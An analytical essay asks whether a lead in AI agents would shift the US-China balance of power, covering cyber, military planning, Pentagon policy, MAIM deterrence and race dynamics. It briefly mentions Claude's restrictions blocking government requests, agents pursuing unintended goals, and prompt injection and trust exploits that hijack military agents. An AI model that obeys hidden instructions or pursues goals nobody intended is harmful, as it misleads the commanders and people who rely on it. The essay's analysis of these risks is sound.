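Agents may favour defenders because defenders can search their own code before releasing it. If an agent finds most of the serious flaws at that stage, attackers with an equally good agent will have fewer left to find. Anthropic expects this to make software far more secure eventually, though it calls the period before then risky. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, based on work with the NCSC, adds that agents could help defenders harden their systems and detect threats. The Congressional Research Service cites a US government contest in which agents sometimes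 found and fixed flaws faster than human teams. In July 2026, OpenAI models tried to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face fought them off with real effort and the help of open-weight models.

Most of this disagreement is about timing. Chismon is warning about the next few years at most, while Anthropic is optimistic about what comes after. The autumn attacks support Chismon so far. They also suggest that the outcome depends heavily on how quickly ordinary organisations fix known weaknesses, which a better American or Chinese model doesn't change by itself.

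Organisations may have little time to prepare. The NCSC responded to the Zero Energy results with a post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the NCSC advised organisations to reassess their resilience now. If open-weight models remain four to seven months behind, anyone will be able to download an agent model capable of matching those results by about the middle of 2027.

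## What would a lead in agents mean for armed forces?

A lead of a few months in agents would mostly help armed forces that already have software ready to take a new model. Today, that software is used more in intelligence and planning than in weapons. Weapons, training and organisation take years to change. A government may also choose not to use its own country's best model, as the Pentagon did in its 2026 dispute with Anthropic. An enemy can still deceive a better agent, and a tired officer can still trust it too much.

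### What agents would do

Armed forces would most obviously use agents to sort information. An F-35 fighter produces terabytes of data on a flight, according to Rickli and Knappe, and analysts often can't keep up. An agent could compare drone video with radar and intercepted radio traffic, detect that a column of trucks had moved, and request another drone to look. Other agents could draft plans and test them by playing the enemy, or order fuel and ammunition before a unit ran short. In the field, agents could coordinate drones so that a soldier could give a goal to a whole group instead of steering each aircraft.

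Some of these uses could arrive much sooner than others. In April 2026 Rickli and Knappe judged that planning, decision support and wargaming were plausible within one to three years. They put self-coordinating swarms and weapons that carry out a whole mission alone more than three years away, and found no documented case of such a swarm in combat. Existing swarms depend on human coordination or scripted routes. In January 2026 the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military, confirmed tests in which one operator controlled more than 200 drones. In an American test, one soldier oversaw three drones that hit several targets at once. These tests are weak evidence of a Chinese lead, because keeping 200 drones in formation is a different task from striking targets with three.

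### One plan, with and without agents

A military staff turns a commander's aim into orders. Most armies divide it into sections for intelligence, operations, logistics and so on, an arrangement that goes back to Napoleon. Suppose a commander wants to defend a ridge and a river. Intelligence officers estimate where the enemy will attack, and operations officers use the estimate to draft two or three plans. Logistics officers check whether there is enough fuel and ammunition for each plan, and send it back if there isn't. The staff then compares the plans, briefs the commander and writes the orders. This process can take 24 to 72 hours, and the enemy may have moved by then.

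*Rethink Napoleonic Staff*, a CSIS study (Jensen and Strohmeyer, 2025), describes the same defence planned with agents. Officers give a planning agent the task, relevant tactics and historical cases, and it drafts several plans. Operations agents check these against supplies, the readiness of units and the enemy's likely routes, and send back corrections. Officers review the results and the commander chooses a plan. If a supply convoy is late, the agents can revise the plan immediately. Jensen and Strohmeyer expect such staffs to do this work in minutes.

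It calls this design the Adaptive Staff and compares it with two others. In a Networked Staff, each section keeps its officers and gets its own agent. In a Relational Staff, teams of agents write complete rival plans and a person chooses among them.

Jensen and Strohmeyer loaded more than 200 texts on doctrine, history and sociology into an AI system and asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to score the three staff designs against three campaigns from Chinese military doctrine. They did not have any of the staffs plan an operation. About ten officers discussed the models' written answers in each of three workshops. The table shows the average scores, where higher is better.

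| Chinese campaign | Networked | Relational | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blockade | 3.37 | 3.60 | 4.07 |
| Missile and air strikes | 4.10 | 3.50 | 4.40 |
| Landing | 3.30 | 4.60 | 4.23 |
| Overall, as published | 3.59 | 3.90 | 4.39 |

The Adaptive Staff came first overall, but the Relational Staff did better against a landing. The Adaptive Staff's three scores average 4.23, not 4.39, so there is an error somewhere in its column, though the design would still rank first. The study reports that the differences are statistically significant, but the 90 scores per design came from three models given the same prompts, so they are not 90 independent judgments.

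A bigger problem is that the models never scored a conventional staff and nobody measured speed, so the scores can't support the study's claim that small staffs with agents produced more workable options, faster, than large traditional ones. Jensen and Strohmeyer call their results "only illustrative" and mainly recommend several years of proper experiments.

### The case for moving first

In *Agentic Warfare Is Here. Will America Be the First Mover?*, Jensen, Tadross and Strohmeyer (2025) argue that the first country to use agents well would have an "overwhelmingly decisive" advantage. An army that decides faster can act before its enemy has finished responding to the previous move. The enemy's orders then arrive too late, and its next decision starts from a worse position. They also fear that a country left behind could never catch up once its rival moved on to still more capable AI.

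Two of the three work for Scale AI, which does substantial business with the Pentagon, as they disclose. In March 2025 the company won a contract for Thunderforge, a project to put agents into military planning. In January 2026 it published a report urging the United States to use its first-mover advantage. The Washington Times (2026) quotes the report's claim that American operational plans take two years to write and are often obsolete when printed. Scale AI was also involved in the CSIS study, which Strohmeyer co-wrote and which used the company's software. The Pentagon's AI office supported that study, according to CSIS's summary, *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*. These advocates may still be right, but their three publications count for less than independent ones would, because Scale AI employees helped write each of them.

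Faster planning by agents would help some military operations more than others. Suppose planning an attack takes 48 hours and moving the troops takes another 72. If agents cut the planning to one hour, the whole operation takes 73 hours instead of 120, so it is only about 1.6 times as fast even though the planning is 48 times as fast. Air defence and missile strikes need much less movement, so faster decisions should help more there.

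### How long armies take to absorb software

The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, calls an American lead of a few months "effectively meaningless from a military standpoint", because armed forces need years to turn AI into an advantage in battle. Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official, told it that most programmes stall between prototype and trusted use. They need clean data, secure computers, clear authority to act, and connections to old systems that were not designed to work with AI.

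Practitioners describe similar obstacles. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 111 current and former officials, officers and outside experts. About a quarter of the answers on what would hold back military use of AI mentioned slow procurement, and many blamed a culture that punishes failure. One respondent expected the military that learned fastest to come out ahead "even if the AI itself is slightly worse".

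The PLA could field a new agent before American forces do, even if China gets the model later. If American forces take 24 months to field an agent, and China gets an equally good model three months later but fields it in 18 months, the PLA will have it in month 21. But this assumes that every new model has to go through the whole process. Once an army has connected its data to a platform and approved the platform for use, it may be able to replace the model inside much faster, so a three-month lead in models could carry over to the battlefield.

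The Pentagon took years to develop the AI platform it used in the American war against Iran, but much less time to add Claude to it. Project Maven, which uses AI to analyse surveillance data, began in 2017. Anthropic's $200 million contract with the Pentagon dated only from July 2025, although the company may have had models on classified networks before that. By the time of the war, the Maven Smart System included Claude, which reportedly proposed hundreds of targets with coordinates and priorities. American forces struck around a thousand targets in the first 24 hours, according to Rickli and Knappe, but it is unclear how many of those strikes depended on Claude, since air forces prepare target lists long before a war.

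Ukraine has changed its equipment and tactics very quickly during the war, but mostly without agents. In 2024, less than 1 percent of its drones used AI. The drones that did were reportedly up to four times as effective as the rest. Their software typically steers the aircraft over the last two kilometres or less, when jamming can cut the pilot's connection, which is a narrow task compared with planning a mission. In April 2026 President Zelensky said that unmanned systems alone had captured an enemy position for the first time, but people were piloting them.

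These cases weaken the absorption objection more for headquarters software than for weapons. They also come from countries at war, which have more reason to take risks than countries at peace.

The need for reliable communications also limits how much a lead in agents would help armed forces. OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon gives access to its models only through the cloud, according to The Cipher Brief, so the military can't build them into weapons or field equipment. An enemy would try to cut that connection early. Small drones couldn't carry the computers needed to run either country's frontier models. Both armies would have to use much smaller models at the front, where a lead in the largest models would help only if it also produced better small ones. In March 2026, the US Army announced a project to develop AI that works without reliable communications, but the project is at an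 early stage.

### The Pentagon's plans

On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a strategy to turn the American military into an "AI-first warfighting force". It treats moving too slowly as a greater risk than moving imperfectly. One priority is developing agents for everything from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes. The Pentagon had already awarded contracts worth $200 million each to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI for work on agents. That January it also signed a $5.6 billion contract with the software company Salesforce, partly to prepare the Army for them. The Cipher Brief criticises the budget for not matching the strategy. That is possible despite these large contracts, because the headline value of a defence contract is often a ceiling on spending.

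In September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, a headquarters under a four-star officer that would bring together the services' scattered drone programmes. *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (Oliverio, 2026) describes it as an answer to a purchasing system that can't keep pace with technology. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that, under a memo of 30 November, the Pentagon is to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and the command is to begin operating by 1 October. Congress has to authorise a new command of this kind, but the officials in charge wrote that Hegseth could delegate existing powers if Congress did not act in time.

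A year is quick for setting up a military headquarters, but AI advances faster than that. Anthropic, for example, released two versions of Claude Fable in the ten weeks before 10 November. A lead in language models also helps the command less than a lead in manufacturing, because its main task is to obtain cheap unmanned systems in large numbers.

### Chinese doctrine and the evidence behind it

The PLA calls its goal "intelligentized warfare", the stage it expects to follow mechanised warfare and warfare based on information networks. Its doctrine aims to paralyse an enemy's command system with cyber, electronic and missile attacks, so that the enemy's forces can't work together. According to Scale AI's report, the PLA has begun reorganising around AI "command brains". Rickli and Knappe write, more cautiously, that the PLA is exploring how several agents could work together.

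Known uses of commercial models are more modest. A Chinese university team reportedly used DeepSeek to generate 10,000 battle scenarios in 48 seconds, though that figure doesn't show whether the scenarios were any good. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, found that DeepSeek had become part of the PLA's effort to modernise military healthcare. Neither case involves an agent working in a Chinese command post. In February 2026 the Pentagon added Alibaba and Baidu to its list of Chinese military companies, but the listing reflects Washington's view of their ties to the PLA, not what the PLA has bought.

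The PLA also lacks recent combat experience, having fought no major war since 1979. American forces have used a frontier model in combat and can learn from what went wrong.

### Who can use the laboratories' models?

The Pentagon needs American companies to agree to its terms. Anthropic's contract barred the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or domestic surveillance, and the company refused to relax these restrictions. The Pentagon responded by labelling Anthropic a supply chain risk, which it had never done to an American company. The label bars the military and its contractors from using Claude.

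Two courts reached opposite conclusions in separate cases over the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. In August 2026 a federal judge in California called the designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). A senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the ban days later, and *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) described the administration as divided over the company. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon under a 2018 law on supply chain security. Anthropic said it was considering further review (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

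The judges in the majority noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. A dispute had also arisen over whether the contract barred its use in an overseas operation already under way. Commanders have good reason to worry about a supplier that might object during a campaign. But Leah Siskind of the FDD called treating American laboratories as security risks "a strategic gift to Beijing".

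The Pentagon probably loses little in model quality from the ban while other American companies are this close to Anthropic. In late October, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was only one point behind Claude Opus 5.5 on Artificial Analysis's index. But contractors that built their software around Claude would have to replace it, which would use up some of the time a lead is supposed to provide.

A Chinese company would find it much harder to refuse its military. Alibaba and Tencent work under close government oversight, and the PLA can download any open-weight model without asking. But the Pentagon can also act without new legislation. It hired four frontier laboratories and then banned one of them under existing law. The Cipher Brief therefore overstates the difference when it concludes that China could put its technology companies to work for its military "tomorrow", while the United States "has to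 pass a bill first". China's models are also somewhat weaker, and it has far fewer chips to run them on.

### Risks that a lead doesn't remove

An enemy will try to fool military agents, for example by using decoys, feeding false signals to sensors, or hiding instructions on web pages the agents are likely to read. In one study cited by Rickli and Knappe, researchers compromised every multi-agent system they tested by exploiting the trust between agents. In the defence of the ridge, a hijacked intelligence agent could report the enemy in the wrong valley, and the planning agent might move the guns without checking the report. The more an army relies on agents, the more its enemy gains by attacking them, so an army with the best agents but poor security could be worse off than one with no agents.

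Agents can also fail without enemy interference. Models still make things up, and war produces incomplete and contradictory data. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's AI centre, co-wrote the foreword to the survey by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues. The foreword warns that military algorithms fail where the data is dirtiest, the testing is weakest and the stakes are highest.

People are supposed to catch these mistakes, but they may trust the machine too much. In Defense One's *AI is about to reshape command structures* (2025), Jensen himself warns that many users without proper training let models replace their own thinking. In a fictional scene in Military Strategy Magazine, an exhausted officer's AI system reports an enemy drone swarm over the Baltics with 98.7 percent confidence. Suppose such a system correctly classifies 98.7 percent of both hostile and harmless objects.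 If 100 of every 100,000 objects are hostile, it raises about 99 correct alarms and about 1,300 false ones, so only about 7 percent of its alarms are real. A well-designed system would account for the rarity of hostile objects in its confidence figure, but the officer can't tell from the screen whether this one does.

Time pressure makes it harder to check targets. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. Ten teams working in parallel would have about 14 minutes for each target, unless they had checked many of them before the war.

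Speed could also make a crisis harder to stop. If two opposing systems each take two minutes to answer the other's last move, they make 30 moves in an hour. A commander who needs half an hour to judge each move would have judged only two. In the survey, 62 percent of respondents put AI that speeds up decisions beyond human control among their top three military concerns. Asked about the United States and China, 54 percent expected AI to increase the risk of escalation and 7 percent expected a reduction. These are opinions, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, supported the survey. Jensen and Strohmeyer, who want faster staffs, also point to the Soviet submarine commanders whose restraint helped prevent escalation in the Cuban Missile Crisis. They suggest that slower staffs with more human judgment may be safer at the start of a blockade.

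A better model may make fewer mistakes, but it doesn't slow the other side down. It could add to the danger if the weaker side responds by letting its own machines act without human approval.

### The UN's attempt to write rules

On 21 November 2026, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start drafting international rules on autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion. Experts have two years to produce a text, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), but the governments did not decide whether the rules would be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. In a survey of American practitioners, 61 percent wanted the United States to pursue arms control for AI-enabled weapons and 10 percent were opposed, so practitioners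 seem keener on limits than their government.

The text would be due in late 2028, about a year after the Autonomous Warfare Command is supposed to start work. Rules on autonomous weapons might also not cover agents that only propose targets for a person to approve, although that is how frontier models have been used in combat so far.

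## Would a lead in agents shift the balance of power?

A lead of about three months in agents probably wouldn't shift the balance of power between the United States and China. A lead of a year or more might, especially if agents also made research much faster. The argument for a decisive lead has four premises: agents multiply skilled labour, the lead lasts or compounds, the leader turns it into power before its rival catches up, and the rival can't offset it. If the premises were independent and each had a 70 percent chance of being true, the chance of all four being true would be about 24 percent (0.7^4). They aren't independent, because a longer lead leaves more time to use it, but all four together are still less likely to be true than any one alone.

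### The case for a decisive lead

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to let one project dominate the world. Superintelligence means AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work. Whether a lead is that large depends largely on the length of the "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to superintelligence. If the nearest rival is three months behind, the leader would finish a week-long takeoff before the rival started, but the two would go through nearly all of a ten-year takeoff together. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) quotes Bostrom's description of a fast takeoff as one lasting "minutes, hours, or days". The acceleration that METR estimated at Anthropic, roughly a doubling of the pace of progress, is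 far short of that.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) makes a more practical case through two scenarios. In the first, Washington has stopped chip smuggling, closed foreign data centres to Chinese laboratories and curbed the distillation of American models. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, so China cannot match a major advance made in 2028 until 2029 or 2030. Other countries choose American AI, which brings in customers and allies and extends the lead. In the second, Washington has done none of this. Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China gains power by adopting them faster at home and selling them cheaply abroad.

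The second scenario weakens Anthropic's claim that model capability matters most, because in it the balance of power shifts towards the country with slightly worse models. Anthropic accepts that capability alone isn't enough. But its example fits the diffusion theory, which stresses wide use over invention, at least as well as it fits the case for staying ahead in research.

Anthropic would also profit from the policies it recommends. It competes with the Chinese laboratories whose access to chips it wants to restrict, and it sells the kind of American AI that it wants Washington to promote abroad. The paper came out on 14 May 2026, the week Trump met Xi Jinping in Beijing, and The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* calls the timing "no coincidence".

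*Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, published in ChinAI, the newsletter of Jeffrey Ding, who developed the diffusion theory, was harsher. It compares the company's policy writing to religious dogma that ignores contrary evidence. That is unfair to parts of Anthropic's paper, which concedes that China has excellent researchers and cheap energy. But Anthropic did write that 2026 would very likely be America's "breakaway opportunity", and by December the best Chinese open-weight model was probably fewer months behind the frontier than at the start of the year.

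### Do agents multiply skilled labour?

A country's power has usually depended on its wealth and the size of its population. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that agents change this by turning capital into labour. A government or company that buys more chips can run more agents, without waiting twenty years for people to grow up and train. National power would then depend heavily on how good the agents are and how many chips there are to run them.

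This premise already holds for software and for parts of AI research. It is weaker for whole projects, where people still often have to step in, and weaker still for physical work. An agent can plan a shipyard's schedule, but the yard still needs welders, steel and dry docks.

More labour also doesn't produce proportionally more progress. To illustrate fully automated AI research, Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a person, which is equivalent to a million researchers. But they then consider a speed-up of only tenfold, enough to fit a decade of AI development into a year. That would still be enormous, and they think an even faster one is possible.

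### Would the lead last?

Anthropic expects a lead in chips to compound into a lasting lead in AI, because it allows more experiments and the resulting models help design their successors. An economic model from RAND also includes feedback from the market. Better technology spreads more widely, its developers learn from that use, and the profits pay for more hardware. RAND varies how quickly investment grows and how tightly hardware limits deployment. China's chip shortage is one such limit, but its cheap models are already widely used, so its developers could do some of this learning too.

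The claim of a 12-to-24-month lead can be checked roughly. Anthropic cites an estimate that tighter controls would give the United States about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. If methods improve sixfold a year and nothing else matters, the lag is:

ln 11 / ln 6 ≈ 1.34 years, or 16 months

This is well within Anthropic's range. But the same formula gives a lag of 13 months for the present ratio of about seven, and the actual lag in early December was about three months. If the formula overestimated the lag by the same proportion under tighter controls, the lag would grow to only about four months. Anthropic could reply that the formula is wrong today because of smuggling, foreign data centres and distillation, so ending them would bring the lag closer to 16 months. The American rule of November 2026 on foreign data centres will test part of that claim.

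A lead of a fixed number of months also becomes more valuable as research speeds up. The table converts a lead in months into the time the same progress would have taken at the earlier, normal pace.

| Pace of AI progress | 3-month lead | 12-month lead | 24-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3 months | 1 year | 2 years |
| Twice as fast | 6 months | 2 years | 4 years |
| Ten times as fast | 2.5 years | 10 years | 20 years |

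Anthropic may already be progressing about twice as fast as before. At that pace, a three-month lead is useful but unlikely to be decisive. If research became ten times as fast, a lead of the same length would matter much more.

### Could the leader use it in time?

*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a study by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, concludes that building artificial general intelligence (AGI) wouldn't automatically make the United States or China dominant. AGI here means AI that performs as well as people on a wide variety of tasks. A state would have to find valuable tasks that AGI could do more cheaply than the alternatives, and it might not always succeed.

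CNAS lists five ways in which AGI could affect national power. One is faster economic growth, but an eight-month lead would add only about 1.3 percent to output even if better agents added two percentage points to annual growth. Another is influence over what people around the world read and believe, which would be greatest if nearly everyone used one company's assistant. But in 2026 people use many assistants, and developers can retrain an open-weight model if they dislike its answers. AGI could also provide new military capabilities, but armed forces take years to absorb them unless the right software is already in place.

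The other two effects, loss of control and political upheaval, could easily hurt the leader. Its agents might pursue goals nobody intended, and it would probably face the worst failures first, without anyone else's experience to learn from. Mass unemployment could also make a country harder to govern. In a study of resilience, RAND finds that a country that loses the race to advanced AI could still pull ahead later if it managed such risks somewhat better.

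Anthropic is more optimistic about speed. It writes that a government controlling a model with a new military capability could field that capability in "weeks, not years". That is plausible for an update to software already in use. But the Pentagon's ban on Claude means that American forces may not be able to use the company's best models, however far ahead of Chinese models they are.

Cyber operations are where a lead in agents is most likely to bring quick gains. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese laboratory had built Claude Mythos Preview first, Beijing would have had first access to a system that finds software flaws and combines them into attacks. That would have been a real advantage for some months. But disabling a country is much harder than breaking into many networks. *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World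 House, points out that cyberattacks have never caused the general collapse of a society, even in Ukraine, where Russia had every reason to use all its capabilities.

The same essay argues that AGI would have no reliable way to reach computers kept off all networks. This is mostly reassuring, but the Stuxnet worm damaged Iranian nuclear equipment controlled by such computers, reportedly after someone carried it in on a USB stick. That took a long, careful operation against one type of target, and an attacker would need many such operations to cripple a country.

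### What the rival could do about it

A country that fell behind would first try to copy the leader or steal from it. Stealing model weights could end a lead in capability within days, so both countries have a reason to try it. CNAS recommends that Washington prepare to reverse-engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first.

Nuclear weapons limit what even a long lead could achieve. Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "subnuclear dominance" for an advantage large enough to subdue rivals but not to stop their nuclear missiles. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could stop those too, and its rivals would be at its mercy. Gaining that monopoly might require tracking every nuclear submarine, locating every mobile launcher or shooting down almost every missile. If a rival had 600 warheads and the leader destroyed 99 percent of them, the remaining six could still destroy several cities.

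Agents might help design better sensors and interceptors, but someone would still have to build and deploy them, which would take years and be hard to hide. A lead of a few months is therefore very unlikely to cancel nuclear deterrence. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, but it couldn't stop the Soviet Union from controlling Eastern Europe or building a bomb. This is only one case, and the United States had few bombs at first and little desire to fight another war.

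The last option is preventive force. Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, once proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. In the early 1960s, American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme but did not act, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. CNAS now wants the United States to run an exercise on when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI.

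### Mutual sabotage as deterrence

Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the Pentagon contractor Scale AI, published "Superintelligence Strategy" in March 2025. They think rival states would sabotage any project that seemed close to achieving a strategic monopoly, and that the expectation of sabotage could keep the peace. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side dares to attack.

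If a state builds a superintelligence and loses control of it, every other state is in danger, and if it keeps control, the state itself is a danger to its rivals. Rivals therefore have a reason to stop the project before it succeeds, and a state that expects this has less reason to begin.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe an escalation ladder that starts with spying on a laboratory's messages and staff. The next step is covert sabotage, such as corrupting training data or making chips fail more often, which engineers might mistake for ordinary faults. If that fails, a state could launch an open cyberattack on a data centre's cooling or power supply, then use missiles, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Protecting a project would be difficult, because an underground data centre could take three to five times as long to build as a normal one, and a rival could sabotage it during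 construction.

Hendrycks and colleagues think this deterrence already exists by default but needs to be maintained. They say governments should make the escalation ladder clear to each other, put large data centres far from cities and allow inspections, so that a rival can tell a bid for dominance from a chatbot service. They also want governments to keep advanced chips away from terrorists and rogue states, which may not respond to threats. They prefer this approach to an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence, because satellites could easily find such a site and China would be unlikely to wait for it to succeed.

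The main criticism of MAIM is that it requires a state to detect a dangerous project before it is finished, which is hard to do. Nuclear deterrence depends on retaliation after an attack, and an attack is hard to miss. AI Frontiers identifies four obstacles to detecting AI projects. Counting chips and data centres doesn't reveal a better algorithm. Progress may come too quickly for spies to report it. The work is spread over many laboratories. Spying on a rival's AI is also hard to distinguish from stealing it, so the spying can itself cause a crisis. The article's main example of progress that outsiders missed is DeepSeek-R1, which surprised senior American officials in January 2025.

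Evidence from 2026 strengthens this criticism. The best American models are unreleased, and most of Anthropic's models that year took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. Colossus 2 could complete a run of that size in under three days, so a rival would have almost no time to notice and respond. The whole project would take longer because a laboratory spends months on research and testing, which a spy inside the company could detect but a satellite couldn't.

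Uncertainty could also make a nervous government attack too early. Suppose it thinks that domination by its rival would be 20 times as bad as attacking the rival's data centres and suffering the consequences. If the attack is sure to work, it is worthwhile when the chance that the rival is about to become dominant is above 5 percent. If the attack works only half the time, the threshold is 10 percent. A government that acted on such odds could attack many harmless projects for each dangerous one, and a rival that knew this might attack first.

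The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the development of smarter-than-human AI, says in *Refining MAIM* that schemes of this kind assume outsiders can detect a level of progress at which intervention would still prevent superintelligence. Nobody has shown where that level is. If it is below that of systems that already have large commercial value, rivals would have to sabotage ordinary products, but if it is higher, they might act too late.

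In defence of MAIM, AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* argues that superintelligence would create these tensions whether or not anyone adopted MAIM. That is a good answer to the charge that Hendrycks and colleagues invented the danger, but it doesn't help a government work out which of its rival's data centres to worry about.

### An American lead and a Chinese lead

A wider American lead in agents could make the United States stronger and its relationship with China more dangerous. The United States would be in a good position to keep and use its lead, because American companies keep the weights of their best models private and the country has about seven times China's compute on which to run agents. The gains would probably appear first in software, research and cyber operations. China would have more reason to steal models and make its own chips. If it came to believe that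 the United States was close to a strategic monopoly, it would also have a reason for sabotage.

A Chinese model that overtook the American ones would probably matter less directly, at least if its developer published the weights as usual, because American companies could then run it too. China would gain customers and prestige but no exclusive capability.

The political effect could be much larger than the technical one. R1 was months behind the best models when it helped cause a fall of almost 17 percent in Nvidia's share price in one day. A Chinese model that was clearly ahead would discredit the belief that export controls protect the American lead. The US government might respond by tightening those controls, restricting Chinese models at home, or pressing American laboratories to release models sooner.

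A Chinese lead in agents would be more serious if China kept the leading model to itself. Anthropic says that Chinese laboratories already seem to be moving away from releasing their best models openly, and Beijing's draft export controls could help it stop a model from being transferred abroad. Even then, a shortage of chips would limit how many copies China could run, unless the model was very efficient. The model would be most useful for work where a few excellent agents are worth more than many good ones, such as finding flaws in widely used software.

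### Is Beijing racing for general AI?

CNAS examined the evidence on whether China is racing to build AGI in four ways and found it mixed. AGI is rising on Beijing's list of priorities, but it isn't the "North Star" for Chinese AI developers that it is in Silicon Valley, and it may never be. This agrees with Kyle Chan's testimony that Beijing puts adoption first. Much of the American debate nonetheless assumes that both countries are racing to build AGI.

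If Beijing ranks AGI below other goals, an American lead in frontier models would hurt it less than American strategists expect, as long as Chinese factories and ministries could get good enough agents. Washington could also create the race it fears by treating every Chinese advance as a bid for dominance. But even if Beijing ranks AGI third today, one frightening American release could quickly move it to first.

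Some Chinese analysts already see the contest as decisive. The commentator Huang Ping argued in July 2026 that the gap was still widening, in an article whose title calls the competition a knockout contest from which China must not be eliminated. After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a Chinese cybersecurity analyst complained that China was "still sharpening our swords" while the other side had suddenly mounted a Gatling gun. Executives at leading Chinese laboratories have said they worry that a chip shortage will leave them further behind.

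Anthropic collected the analyst's and the executives' remarks to support its case for export controls, so they aren't a balanced sample of Chinese opinion. Chinese executives who want state support or American chips also have a reason to stress their difficulties. Still, these remarks differ sharply from the claim, which Anthropic attributes to Chinese officials and state media, that export controls are futile. Chinese views of the race vary, and the officials who decide policy say less in public than the commentators do.

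### Is the fear of a leapfrog itself dangerous?

Two countries can make each other less safe even if neither wants a disaster. Suppose each must choose whether to test a new agent properly or rush it into use. The winner of the race gains 100 points and the loser loses 100, and if both make the same choice, they are equally likely to win. Each country that rushes adds five percentage points to the risk of an accident that would take 1,000 points from each. The table shows the average scores, with country A's first.

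| | B tests | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A tests | 0, 0 | −150, +50 |
| A rushes | +50, −150 | −100, −100 |

Each side does better by rushing, whatever the other does, so both rush and end up with −100, although both could have had 0. Now suppose that the winner gains only 40 points and the loser loses only 40. If B tests, A averages −10 by rushing and gets 0 by testing. If B rushes, A gets −100 by rushing and −90 by testing. The same holds for B, so testing is now the better choice for both.

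The numbers are invented, but the example shows why beliefs about the prize matter. If governments wrongly think a short lead would be decisive, they'll take risks that the real prize doesn't justify. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, warn that expecting an overwhelming and lasting first-mover advantage is a serious danger to the United States. They recommend making the country's AI industry more resilient and preparing defences against an enemy's AI-enabled weapons. In the example, such measures would reduce what a country loses by coming second.

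Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in a race might accept a more than 10 percent risk of losing control of AI. When Manhattan Project scientists worried that the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere, the physicist Arthur Compton set the limit for that risk at three in a million. The Washington Examiner's *Mutually assured malfunction and the new AI cold war* reports that Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman used game theory to study a race to superintelligence and concluded that it would raise the risks of war, loss of control and damage to democracy.

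Anthropic also thinks a close race discourages testing, but it wants American laboratories to have a lead long enough to give them time for safety work. The company's delay in releasing Mythos Preview gives this some support, since a laboratory with a competitor one week behind might not have waited. Anthropic also argues that China would be more willing to cooperate with a country that was clearly ahead. However, the policies meant to lengthen the lead could convince Beijing that it has to move faster or hide more. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, would rather rely on mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. This needs less trust in the leader's good intentions, but each country would have to believe the other was holding back.

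Some evidence suggests that competition already affects policy. In September 2026 Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). According to Anthropic, only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results by 2025. Competition could explain this, but so could weak regulation or a lack of staff. Moonshot removed cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training, which shows that a laboratory under heavy competitive pressure can still give up some capability for safety.

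### The talks since May 2026

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. Chinese and American teams discussed AI again shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington in September, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). During the visit, Xi said the two countries could work together to prevent the misuse of AI, according to China's official account of the meeting, cited in Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026).

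The visit produced two agreements, one to hold regular talks on AI's risks and benefits and one to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are almost identical. The White House calls the technology "super intelligence", the name Trump prefers, while China's State Council calls it AI.

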